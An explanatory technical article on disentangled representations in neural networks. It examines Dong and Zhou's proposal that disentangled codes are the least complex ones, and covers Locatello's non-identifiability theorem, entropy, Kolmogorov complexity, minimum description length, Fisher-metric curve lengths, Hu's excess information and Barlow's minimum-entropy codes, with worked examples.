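# Disentangled representations as low-complexity representations, and how the complexity of a representation is measured

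## What is a disentangled representation, and what is complexity?

In machine learning, a disentangled representation is an encoding of data in which each underlying quantity that varies between examples, such as an object's size or colour, has its own unit or small group of units. A unit is a number that a neural network computes between its input and output, typically the activation of a single neuron. In 2019 Xiao Dong and Ling Zhou proposed that disentangled representations are the least complex ones, and that training should therefore penalise complexity. Whether they are right depends largely on how "disentangled" and "complex" are defined, and researchers define both words in several ways.

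### One picture, four factors

In a simple example dataset, each colour picture is 64 pixels by 64 and shows a single disc on a black background. Each picture consists of 12,288 numbers, three per pixel, but the discs differ in only four ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size and hue. These four properties, called the factors of variation, determine every pixel. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the usual assumption as a two-step process: the factors z are drawn from some distribution, and then the observation x, which is all the learner receives, is generated from them.

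An encoder maps the picture to a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder maps the code back to a picture. Training an autoencoder adjusts both maps together until the decoder's output resembles the original. The encoder might produce the four factors, one per unit. It might just as well produce four mixtures of them, with position plus size in one unit and position minus size in another. The decoder can undo the mixing, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which kind of code the network has learned.

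The difference matters to people who try to interpret networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, describes an easy case in which a neuron activates strongly at the word "blue" and stays near zero elsewhere. When a researcher changes that activation, the model's output moves towards or away from blue-related concepts, so the researcher can label the neuron and use it to control the output. Often, though, a single neuron responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, which is called polysemanticity. One cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. Interpreters have therefore moved from studying neurons to studying directions and other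 geometric structures. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that "feature" may now mean a neuron, a linear direction, or an element of a dictionary that a second network learns. A disentangled code would spare interpreters much of the search for features, since each unit (or small group of units) would already be one.

### Independence, one unit per factor, and linear readout

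No formal definition of disentanglement is generally accepted. Locatello and colleagues work from the intuition that a change in one factor should change one component of the representation. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) defined disentanglement through symmetries. Moving the disc and resizing it are separate transformations of the world, and a disentangled representation splits into subspaces that each respond to only one of them. As *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) notes, this definition leaves open how many dimensions each subspace has and which coordinates describe it. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) instead puts the condition on the decoder, requiring that varying one learned factor change the output exactly as varying the matching true factors would.

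Under these definitions, and in much casual use, lie three properties that people often run together.

Independence means that the value of one unit carries no information about the others. It is very easy to achieve. The draft textbook chapter *Distributed Representations* gives the extreme example of a code that is zero for every input, which has perfectly independent units but is useless. Independence also depends on the data as much as on the code. If the large discs in the collection tend to be red, a code with one unit for size and one for hue has dependent units, even though it represents size and hue separately.

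Having one unit per factor is closest to what the word "disentangled" suggests. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *DCI-ES*, measure this property with two scores, building on those that Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. They train a probe, a small model that predicts the true factors from the code, and tabulate how much each unit matters for each factor. For unit i, they take its shares of importance across the K factors, compute the entropy of those shares (a measure of spread, defined below) with logarithms to base K, and subtract it from one. The result, D, is 1 if the unit matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The second score, completeness or C, does the same for each factor across the units. Both scores are needed because D is still 1 when three units share the horizontal position and hold nothing else, while C for that factor is below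 1.

Linear readout means that a weighted sum of the units recovers the factor. Eastwood and colleagues show that a code can allow this without having the previous property. If the code mixes all the factors linearly and in equal measure, a linear probe recovers every factor perfectly, yet the code scores D = 0. Conversely, if one unit holds only the cube of the disc's size, size has its own unit, but no weighted sum recovers it exactly.

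So a successful linear probe for hue is no evidence that the network has a hue neuron. This matters for interpretability work, where probes are often linear classifiers. It also helps explain why different disentanglement metrics do not always agree on which codes are disentangled, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) found in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

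### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Suppose a learner sees unlimited pictures and no labels. Can it find the code with one unit per factor? Locatello and colleagues proved that in general it cannot. Let z₁, …, z_d be two or more independent variables with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. (Formally, the partial derivative of each output with respect to each input is non-zero almost everywhere.)

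Two variables are enough to see it. Let z₁ be the disc's horizontal position and z₂ its size, in units that make each a standard normal variable, and let them be independent. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence. So u₁ and u₂ are again two independent standard normal variables. A scatter plot of z is a round cloud that looks the same when rotated.

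The decoder g draws the picture from z. A second decoder, g′, takes u, rotates it back to z and applies g. When their inputs are standard normal, g and g′ produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so even a billion pictures would not be enough to tell which decoder made them. But if g′ made them, the basic quantities are u₁ and u₂, and raising u₁ alone makes the disc slide and shrink at once. An encoder that is disentangled for one decoder is therefore entangled for the other.

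The rotated code has two of the three properties. Its parts are independent, and linear readout works, with z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2. But it doesn't have separate units for position and size. Each unit matters equally for both, so D = 0.

The theorem also applies to non-normal distributions, because it allows curved maps. If the mixing is linear and the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, linear independent component analysis (ICA) can recover them. For example, if z is uniform on a square, a rotation turns the square into a diamond, so the outline reveals the rotation. But the proof uses a curved map. It stretches each variable separately until it is uniform, then until it is normal, multiplies the result by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, and undoes the stretching. Any of the infinitely many such matrices works. For the square, the output is still uniform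 on the original square, but the mixture is curved, so a linear readout can't recover the original variables either.

The theorem has a narrower reach than its reputation suggests. It covers independent factors only, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. More to the point, it rules out learning without inductive biases, meaning anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one solution to another. It does not rule out learning with them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes the same point from the side of the data: the theorem takes no account of structure that real-world processes may have, and some models may naturally settle on z rather than on its mixture. The bias has to do two jobs, though. It has to single out one solution, and the world has to be such that this solution is the true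 one. (The same team's experiments with more than 12,000 trained models bear on how well existing biases do this, which is a separate question from the proof.)

Linear ICA is an old example of a bias that works. Zhou and Klindt (2026) give a recent one in *Complete or Sparse*, for networks that learn from labels. They proved that, for a particular family of sparse, non-negative factors, each neuron must carry one factor if the network has exactly as many neurons as factors, its activations are non-negative, and there is a penalty on their energy. Non-negativity helps because a 45-degree rotation makes some non-negative points negative, so the representation can't be rotated freely.

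Theorists call the general property identifiability, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine the factors up to reordering and rescaling. This requires more than consistency across training runs, which *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes from agreement with the true factors. Ten runs that all arrive at u would be consistent but would not match the true factors.

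A preference for low complexity is another candidate for the missing bias. Everything then turns on how one counts.

### Entropy, Kolmogorov complexity and description length

Entropy measures the average information in a random source. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x).

Suppose the discs are red half the time, green a quarter of the time, and blue or yellow an eighth of the time each. The entropy of hue is then 1.75 bits. Encoding red, green, blue and yellow as 0, 10, 110 and 111 gives an average code length of exactly 1.75 bits, and no uniquely decodable code has a shorter average. In general, the shortest possible average code length for a variable X lies between its entropy H(X) and H(X) + 1 (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

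The joint entropy of several variables is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and it equals that sum only if they are independent. The total correlation is the sum minus the joint entropy. If each hue always came with its own size, hue and size would have 1.75 bits of entropy each but only 1.75 bits jointly, so the total correlation would be 1.75 bits.

Entropy is a property of the source and doesn't depend on what the messages contain. A source that sends one of two novels has at most one bit of entropy, however long the novels are. Kolmogorov complexity instead measures a single object. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second records fair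 coin tosses, and its shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string. The third is irregular but has roughly four times as many 0s as 1s, and its complexity lies in between, at about 7,200 bits by the entropy formula. At most one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, so a preference for low K is a strong one.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string depends on the programming language used to describe it. Grünwald and Vitányi explain why this matters less than one would expect. A Java program combined with a Java-to-LISP compiler written in LISP works as a LISP program. A string's complexities in the two languages therefore differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages and not on the string, a result known as the invariance theorem. The theorem fixes K only up to that constant, which can be large relative to the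 length of a short string.

The other caveat is that no program can compute K(x) for every x, because such a program could also solve halting problems that are known to be unsolvable. K(x) can still be approximated from above. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) describes the procedure, which runs more and more programs in parallel and records the length of the shortest one found so far that prints x. Any file compressor also gives an upper bound. In general, it is impossible to prove that no shorter program exists.

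Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are more closely related than their definitions suggest. For a source with a computable distribution, the average Kolmogorov complexity of its messages is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the distribution plus a constant. So once the distribution has been described, an ordinary entropy code compresses the messages nearly as well as the ideal code.

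The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns this into a usable method. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, put it in a sentence: the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of it. In its simplest form, one picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that describe the data with its help. Grünwald illustrates it with curve fitting. A polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through any n points (with distinct x-values) and leaves no errors to record, but its coefficients cost many bits. A straight line is cheap and leaves large errors. The minimum usually falls somewhere between.

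If H assigns probabilities to data, L(D|H) has a natural value, −log₂ P(D|H). L(H) has no natural value because it depends on the coding scheme for hypotheses, and the same hypothesis can be short in one scheme and long in another. One later remedy replaces the separate description of H with a penalty for the flexibility of the whole model class. For n tosses of a coin of unknown bias, Grünwald and Roos derive a penalty of ½ log₂ n bits up to a constant, or about five bits for a thousand tosses. This works well for coins, but for a network with millions of weights someone still has to choose a scheme, and the measured complexity depends on that choice.

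For the discs, the two-part sum might be the length of the decoder's description, counted once, plus the lengths of each picture's code and a list of the pixels that the decoder gets wrong in that picture. The all-zero code no longer gives the smallest total, because its lists of wrong pixels are very long.

### Complexity of what?

That last sum adds bits that describe different things. When people call a representation simple or complex, they may be referring to any of four objects, and it is easy to get a low complexity score on any one of them with a useless representation.

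| Object | What one counts, for the discs | A useless way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| The code's values | Bits for the numbers that stand for each picture | Give every picture the code zero |
| The maps into and out of the code | How complicated a function leads from pixels to code, or from code to pixels or factors | Let the encoder copy the pixels |
| The weights | Bits for the network's stored parameters | Set every weight to zero |
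| The computation | The steps that lead from input to output | Look up each answer in a gigantic table |

The complexity of an encoder can differ from that of the code it produces. Copying the pixels is about as simple as an encoder can be, but raw pixels are a hard code to use. Eastwood and colleagues treat the capacity a probe needs to extract the factors as a property of the representation, and raw images do poorly with a linear probe. The complexity of a map can also differ from that of its weights, since many settings of the weights compute the same function. The weights can in turn be simpler than the computation, just as a short program can run for a long time. A few lines of code will print a million digits of π, and Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time. Interpretability researchers mostly care about the computation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic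 Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the aim of their field as finding a succinct algorithmic process that explains a model's decisions.

The rotated pair is a good test of which measures could favour a disentangled code. A measure that depends only on the distribution of the code's values cannot, because z and u have the same distribution, and hence the same entropy and the same total correlation of zero. Measuring the Kolmogorov complexity K of the maps barely helps. Each decoder is the other composed with a rotation, so their complexities differ by at most the length of a program for the rotation, plus a constant. A program for a 45-degree rotation is very short, so the difference is about as small as the amount K can vary with the choice of programming language.

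If complexity is measured by the decoder's weights, whether the disentangled code is simpler depends on the penalty. If the decoder begins with an ordinary linear layer, that layer can absorb the rotation without changing the sum of the squared weights, which standard weight decay penalises. For example, a first layer that passes position and size straight on has weights 1, 0, 0 and 1, and after the rotation all four weights are ±0.71. The squares add up to 2 in both cases, but the sum of the absolute values rises from 2 to about 2.83, and the number of non-zero weights rises from two to four. A penalty on either of those would therefore favour the code that keeps position and size apart.

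## What does the least-complexity proposal claim?

Xiao Dong and Ling Zhou, computer scientists at Southeast University in Nanjing, made the proposal in two short papers. *Gauge theory and twins paradox of disentangled representations* (Dong and Zhou, 2019) defines a disentangled representation of some data as the least complex computation that generates the data. The follow-up, *Deep network as memory space* (Dong and Zhou, 2019), predicts that if training makes a network as simple as possible, disentanglement will be a "natural byproduct".

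Both papers borrow heavily from physics. Physicists can derive many laws from a principle of least action, under which a system moving between two states takes a path that makes a quantity called the action stationary, and often minimal. Dong and Zhou want the same principle for neural networks, with complexity as the action. Their analogies extend to black holes, but the argument about disentanglement requires only a measure of complexity and a reason to think that the least complex network separates the factors.

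### A network as a curve

A network applies its layers one after another, and each layer slightly changes the map computed so far. Before the first layer, this map is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. After the last layer, it is the target function, for example the one that labels pictures correctly. An earlier paper, *Geometrization of deep networks for the interpretability of deep learning systems* (Dong and Zhou, 2019), replaces these steps with a continuous flow g_t, where t runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The network then becomes a curve through a space in which every point is a function. The architecture limits which curves are possible, and the parameters determine which one the network follows.

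Two networks that compute the same function correspond to two curves with the same endpoints, and one curve may be longer than the other. Dong and Zhou define a network's complexity as the length of its curve, so it depends on how the network computes the function as well as on the function itself.

Measuring the length of a curve requires a metric, a rule for the length of a very small step. Dong and Zhou consider metrics based on energy, such as the sum of the squared parameters, and metrics based on information, which also account for how much a change in the parameters alters the output. They choose the Fisher information metric, partly because of a theorem that, under mild conditions, it is the only metric on smooth probability distributions (up to a constant factor) that stays the same under every smooth relabelling of the data space.

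Suppose a network with parameters θ produces the output y with probability p(y; θ). A small change dθ alters this distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is then approximately

D ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ(θ) dθᵢ dθⱼ, where gᵢⱼ(θ) = E[(∂ ln p/∂θᵢ)(∂ ln p/∂θⱼ)].

The numbers gᵢⱼ are the Fisher metric. A curve θ(t) has the length

Length = ∫₀¹ √( Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ(θ(t)) θ̇ᵢ θ̇ⱼ ) dt,

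where the dots mark rates of change. Dong and Zhou give the metric without writing out this integral. (The earlier paper has an integral for a general metric but leaves out the square root, which makes it what geometers call the energy of the curve. The curve with the least energy is also the shortest, travelled at constant speed.)

For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the metric is the single number 1/(p(1 − p)). Moving p from 0.50 to 0.51 covers a Fisher length of 0.020. Moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 covers 0.083, about four times as much, because it halves the chance of tails. Similarly, a large network whose output hardly reacts to changes in its weights can be less complex than a small, sensitive one.

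There is a gap in the definition. The Fisher metric compares different parameter settings of a network, but the curve from the identity to the target runs through the layers of a single network whose parameters are fixed. The earlier paper bridges the gap by treating the parameters as the velocity of the curve. It then gives a cost for training,

E = ∫₀¹ ⟨θ, I(θ)θ⟩ dt + Loss(θ),

where I(θ) is the matrix of the gᵢⱼ, estimated from the training data, and Loss is the usual training error. The expression ⟨θ, I(θ)θ⟩ is the square of the Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of network complexity from *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017).

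Dong and Zhou modelled this cost on image registration, in which a program deforms one anatomical image until it matches another. The cost there is also the energy of the deformation plus the remaining mismatch, and the best deformation is a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in a curved space. Training a network is then a search for the shortest curve from the identity to a function that does the task. The metric is fixed in image registration, but the Fisher metric changes with the parameters and the data, so Dong and Zhou acknowledge that the usual geodesic equation no longer applies. They compare this to general relativity, where matter bends the space it moves through, but they offer no method of their own for finding the curve.

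### The argument from quantum circuits

Dong and Zhou use an analogy with quantum computing to explain why the shortest curve should separate the factors. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and two qubits are entangled when their joint state holds information that neither qubit holds alone. In a disentangled state, the information is in the individual qubits, so one can work on it one qubit at a time, which resembles what people want from a disentangled code.

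The link with curves comes from Nielsen, Dowling and colleagues, in *Quantum Computation as Geometry*. A quantum computation on n qubits is a transformation U of their joint state, and its difficulty is usually the number of gates, the elementary operations that each act on one or two qubits. Nielsen and colleagues replace the sequence of gates with a continuous path from the identity to U. A Hamiltonian H, the operator that determines how a quantum state evolves, drives the motion. They write H as a sum of terms that each act on a particular group of qubits with some strength h, and they charge for every moment of the path

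F(H) = √( Σ′ h² + p² Σ″ h² ).

The first sum covers the terms that involve one or two qubits, and the second covers all the others. The penalty p is very large (4ⁿ in their proof), so coupling three or more qubits at once greatly increases F. The length of a path is the integral of F over time.

They proved that the length d of the shortest path is, up to a constant factor, a lower bound on the number of one- and two-qubit gates needed to produce U exactly. They also proved that on the order of n⁶d³ gates are enough to approximate U.

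Dong and Zhou conclude that the least complex circuit for U is a disentangled representation of U, because each of its gates acts on only one or two qubits. But the same is true of the gates in a needlessly long circuit. Small gates also don't guarantee a disentangled result. A single two-qubit gate can turn two qubits that are both 0 into a Bell pair, which is entangled. If the target state is entangled, the least complex circuit for preparing it still produces that entanglement.

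A bigger problem is that Nielsen and colleagues know from the start which parts are separate. The qubits are given, and the penalty p is defined in terms of them. Someone who wants to disentangle pictures has pixels but no list of parts, and the whole task is to find the parts. The metrics also differ, since Dong and Zhou class the quantum cost as energy-based but choose an information-based metric for networks, which has no counterpart to p.

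### The mixed code and the twins

The gauge-theory paper is mainly a reply to Locatello and colleagues, who proved that independent factors z always have thoroughly mixed versions z′ = f(z) with exactly the same distribution. Dong and Zhou accept that a decoder alone gives no grounds for choosing between z and z′, but they object that an autoencoder also has an encoder, which works on individual pictures and not on distributions. In their account, both codes go through the same decoder. Given z′ instead of z, it produces pictures with the right distribution, but not the pictures that went into the encoder. Encoding and decoding through z and through z′ therefore give different curves with different complexities. Dong and Zhou call the less complex code the disentangled one and take it to be z, but they don't calculate either complexity.

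They compare this with the twins paradox in relativity, in which one twin stays at home while the other flies away and comes back younger. The twins' situations differ, even though motion is relative, because only the travelling twin accelerated. Similarly, the difference between z and z′ shows up only when one examines the whole trip from picture to code and back. The "gauge theory" in the title refers to the geometry behind this. Each distribution has a "fibre" above it that contains all the data with that distribution. The codes z and z′ lie on the same fibre, so comparing their distributions cannot distinguish them.

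In the follow-up, Dong and Zhou conclude that complexity must be part of the training objective, and they call the assumption that unsupervised learning has no inductive bias "meaningless". But a preference for low complexity is an inductive bias, and the theorem allows for those. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to be explicit about the biases they use. Dong and Zhou have supplied one, which is useful but does not refute the theorem.

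The proposal also leaves open whether the bias picks out the true factors. If "disentangled" means "least complex", the proposal is true by definition, but it remains to be shown that the least complex code gives each factor its own unit. Neither paper proves that the shortest curve does this, reports an experiment, or gives an algorithm for computing the complexity term during training.

### A test with two numbers

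We can check some of this by hand. Let the disc's position z₁ and size z₂ again be independent standard normal variables, and let a sensor report them directly, so the data are x = (z₁, z₂). One autoencoder copies its input, so its encoder and decoder weight matrices are both the 2×2 identity. A second autoencoder's encoder rotates the pair by 45 degrees into the mixtures u₁ and u₂, and its decoder rotates them back. Both reconstruct the data perfectly. The table compares them on four measures of complexity. The Fisher measures need a probability distribution, so we add Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the outputs.

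| Cost | Position and size apart | 45-degree mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared decoder weights | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute decoder weights | 2 | 2.83 |
| Squared Fisher–Rao norm of the decoder | 2 | 2 |
| Fisher length of encoder plus decoder | 0 | 2.16 |

As before, the rotation doesn't change the ordinary weight decay penalty, but it does change a penalty on absolute weights. After a rotation by an angle α, the absolute weights sum to 2(|cos α| + |sin α|), which is lowest at 0 and 90 degrees and highest at 45.

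Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved the general version in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, for autoencoders with one linear encoder layer and one linear decoder layer. Without a penalty, mixing the units by any invertible matrix and undoing the mixing in the decoder leaves the loss unchanged. A penalty on the squared weights of both layers rules out most of these mixtures but still allows every rotation and reflection. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) uses a squared-weight penalty with a different strength for each unit, which leaves only reflections at the best solutions. The units then line up with the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. These match the true factors if the factors vary by different amounts and the data are a rotation of them, but not in general.

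The third row is awkward for Dong and Zhou because it comes from the only Fisher cost they turn into a training objective. For this decoder, the squared norm is the average of |Wz|², where W is the weight matrix and z is the code. That is the mean squared size of the output, so two decoders that produce the same outputs get the same score. Estimating the Fisher matrix from training errors, as the formula in their earlier paper does, makes this worse, because the gradients of squared error are all zero when reconstruction is perfect. Every perfect autoencoder then has a complexity of zero.

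Calculating the last row requires a definition of length, which is missing. One way to define it is to treat the map at each depth as a matrix A whose output has the same noise at every depth. For standard normal inputs, the Fisher length of a small change in A is then the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its entries. The shortest route from the identity to a 45-degree rotation is a straight line, with length √(4(1 − cos 45°)) ≈ 1.08. The mixed autoencoder goes from the identity to the rotation and back, for a total length of 2.16, while the other stays at the identity. (With a decoder that does not rotate back, as in Dong and Zhou's account, the total would be 1.08.) Under this definition, Dong and Zhou are right that z is less complex than z′ when the encoder is included.

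But suppose a different sensor reports u₁ and u₂ instead of position and size. The readings have exactly the same distribution as before, and copying them is still the least complex option by both Fisher length and absolute weights. The copied code now consists of mixtures, though, and recovering position and size requires a 45-degree rotation, so both measures rank the wrong code as simplest. They are lowest for the code closest to the raw data, which is disentangled only if the sensor's readings already are.

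A good complexity measure would still rule out some of the mixtures that the theorem permits, because they involve extremely convoluted maps. Simple mixtures such as this rotation remain a problem, since they add little or no complexity.

Autoencoders for real pictures raise another difficulty, because a perfect autoencoder computes the identity, which is where the curve starts. The shortest curve therefore has length zero, and the network leaves its input unchanged. A narrow middle layer, such as one that compresses 12,288 pixel values into four units, prevents this. But the curve then has to leave the space of invertible maps from pictures to pictures, and the formulas in the 2019 papers don't cover that case.

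### A least-action cost that trains

A cost of this general kind can work in practice, at least for classification. Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2020), in *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks*, apply the idea to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input: x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k(x_k). They penalise the total movement of the data,

C = Σ_k ‖v_k(x_k)‖²,

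which is easy to compute because the network produces every v_k anyway. They avoid the problem of changing dimensions by splitting the network into three parts. An encoder first sets the dimension, a series of blocks then moves the data around within it, and a final classifier reads off the answer. The penalty applies only to the middle part.

In one experiment, a nine-block network had to tell apart two concentric circles of points. It classified all the test points correctly when its starting weights were carefully chosen. When they were much too large, average accuracy over 100 runs fell to 98%, and the points moved chaotically from block to block. Penalizing this movement raised the average to 99.7%. Karkar and colleagues also trained nine-block networks from many different starting weights on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR10, and the networks that moved their data less tended to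 have higher test accuracy.

This supports the broader claim that shorter paths go with better generalisation. It is weak evidence for the claim about disentanglement, because the experiments measure accuracy and the cost uses Euclidean distance instead of the Fisher metric. The cost would also fail in the same way on the two-sensor problem, because copying moves nothing and so has zero cost.

### Excess information

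Hu, a researcher at Adobe, proposed a similar idea in December 2025 without using curves or physics. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* addresses how a machine could discover concepts in raw experience, and measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, K.

Hu treats an agent's whole experience as one long string, I, and considers ways to split it into parts P₁ and P₂. The split has to be reversible in a strong sense: given any two of I, P₁ and P₂, a very short program can produce the third. Bits and their parity have this property, since any two of a, b and (a XOR b) determine the remaining one. The excess information of a split is

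Δ = K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I),

the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately instead of describing the whole. Up to logarithmic terms, it is the sum of two kinds of waste:

Δ ≈ [K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(P₁, P₂)] + K(P₁, P₂ | I).

The bracket measures the information that both parts contain, which is therefore counted twice. The last term measures the information in the parts that is not in the experience. The best split is the one with the smallest Δ.

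If a disc in a 1,000-frame film jumps at random among 256 horizontal positions and never changes size, its positions take about 8,000 bits to record and its size only a few. Splitting the film into position and size therefore leaves excess information close to zero. Another way to split it is into position plus size and position minus size. Each of these parts contains the whole random sequence of positions, so together they take about 16,000 bits. The excess is then about 8,000 bits, so in this example excess information clearly identifies position and size as the natural factors.

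Excess information can distinguish position and size from their 45-degree mixtures because the two behave so differently over time. If both were independent draws from a normal distribution in every frame, the mixtures would be too. Both pairs would then take about the same number of bits, apart from rounding, and have close to zero excess. So excess information helps when the data contain a pattern that mixing would duplicate, but otherwise it still can't distinguish the original variables from rotated ones.

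Putting everything into P₁ and leaving P₂ empty also trivially achieves a low excess. Hu acknowledges this and answers that concepts must come with compressors that work with limited computation. The parts then compete for pieces of the data. Roughly, a disputed piece X goes to the part that allows the shorter description of it, P₁ if K(X | P₁) is smaller and P₂ if K(X | P₂) is. (The exact rule also counts the information needed to locate X inside the enlarged part.) Repeating such moves is the "dialectics" of the title. An empty part might gain some data this way, but Hu does not prove that the competition ends with one factor in each part.

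Hu proves that a given string A has at most about 2^L splits with an excess of L bits or less, up to a factor that grows only polynomially with K(A), so low-excess splits are rare. Another theorem covers the case where one agent conveys a split to another by sending a short hint for each part, such as a few examples. If the intended parts are the ones with the shortest descriptions given the hints, the combined complexity of the hints must be at least the excess of the split, up to logarithmic terms. Short hints can therefore pick out only low-excess splits. A third result narrows the set of competing splits by showing that some ways of moving information between parts are impossible. None of these theorems shows that a low-excess split matches the true factors of variation.

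Hu reads the theorem of Locatello and colleagues more accurately than Dong and Zhou do. Hu takes it to mean that ordinary objectives are missing something, because they ignore how complicated an explanation is. Hu proposes adding a bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity, which is compatible with the theorem.

In practice, a real compressor has to replace K. For text, Hu suggests using a language model and adding up −log₂ of the probability it assigns to each token. One procedure sorts texts into groups at random, shows the model a few members of each group, and moves every text to the group whose examples let the model encode it in the fewest bits, repeating until the groups stop changing. Another looks for the point where a document changes character by encoding the parts before and after each possible break under different prompts and choosing the break that gives the shortest total. Hu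 reports no test scores for either procedure. For vectors with a simple Gaussian code, the competition between groups reduces to k-means, a standard clustering method from the 1960s, so at least one very basic version of the method works.

Hu's most ambitious proposal is an experiment to test the idea. It would start with a deliberately weak compressor, use the competition to find features that shorten the total code, add those features to the data, and repeat. Hu hypothesizes that after a modest number of rounds the features would be about as useful as those that neural networks learn today, but leaves the experiment to future work.

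## Does a shorter code have more independent parts?

Hu's excess information compares the cost of describing parts separately with the cost of describing the whole. The same comparison is older, and easier to compute, with entropy in place of Kolmogorov complexity. For a code with units Y₁, …, Yₙ, the extra cost of compressing the units separately is the total correlation, TC, so

Σ H(Yᵢ) = H(Y₁, …, Yₙ) + TC(Y₁, …, Yₙ).

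This holds for every code. Whether a shorter code has more independent parts depends on which of the three terms stays fixed while the code gets shorter.

### Codes that lose nothing

Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, keep the joint entropy fixed. They were motivated by a problem from neuroscience: to learn whether an event predicts reward or punishment, an animal has to know how often the event happens anyway. Suppose one unit of its sensory code stands for "red" and is on a tenth of the time, and another stands for "moving" and is on a fifth of the time. If the units are independent, red moving things turn up a fiftieth of the time, and the animal can work out the frequency of any other combination from the same two numbers. If the units are dependent, it also needs to know how often they are on together.

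Barlow and colleagues look for the lossless code with the smallest sum of unit entropies. A lossless code only relabels the inputs, so its joint entropy equals the entropy of the inputs, and any reduction in the sum reduces the total correlation by the same amount. When the total correlation is zero, the code is factorial, meaning that the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its units' values.

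Suppose an input consists of two independent bits, a and b, which are each 1 with probability 0.1. One code stores a and b. Another stores a and their exclusive-or, a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ. The second code is also lossless, because a and a XOR b together determine b. But a XOR b is 1 with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so it has more entropy than b.

| Probability of a 1 | Code | Sum of unit entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
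|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | a and b | 0.469 + 0.469 = 0.938 | 0.938 | 0 |
| 0.1 | a and a XOR b | 0.469 + 0.680 = 1.149 | 0.938 | 0.211 |
| 0.5 | a and b | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | a and a XOR b | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 0 |

With the biased bits, the sum is smallest for a and b. With fair bits, a and a XOR b have an equally small sum, because a XOR b is also a fair bit and is independent of a. The normally distributed position and size have the same problem, because a 45-degree rotation turns them into another independent pair.

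The success with biased bits doesn't contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because their proof is about variables with a density. A curved map can stretch and squeeze such variables until the mixture has the right distribution. A lossless code for two bits can only rearrange the four words, so the list of their probabilities (0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01) doesn't change. Painsky, Rosset and Feder (2015), in *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets*, show that if some rearrangement makes the bits independent, the sorted list of word probabilities determines each bit's probability. If no two words are equally likely, it also determines the bits, up to their order and the choice of which value to call 1.

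Ties between words can spoil this. Add a third independent bit, c, which is also 1 with probability 0.1. Let the third unit store c, and let the first two units store a and b in that order when c is 1, but in reverse order when c is 0. These units have the same entropies as a, b and c and are just as independent, yet the first unit now holds a in some cases and b in others. *The Information Sieve* (2015) notes the general problem, that data may split into independent components in more than one way. One way around it is to assume more about the mixing. Yeredor, whose work Painsky and colleagues describe, assumed that the data are XOR mixtures of independent bits and proved that the original bits are then unique up to order. (None of them can be a fair coin, for the reason in the table.)

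Even where the best code is unique, finding it is hard. There are 2ⁿ words of n bits, and a lossless code can rearrange them in (2ⁿ)! ways. Barlow and colleagues worked on the 7-bit codes of keyboard characters, which have 128! rearrangements, a 216-digit number. They approximated the best one by repeatedly recoding pairs, triples and larger groups. Painsky and colleagues class the general problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They offer a search algorithm for exact solutions and a series of linear problems for close approximations.

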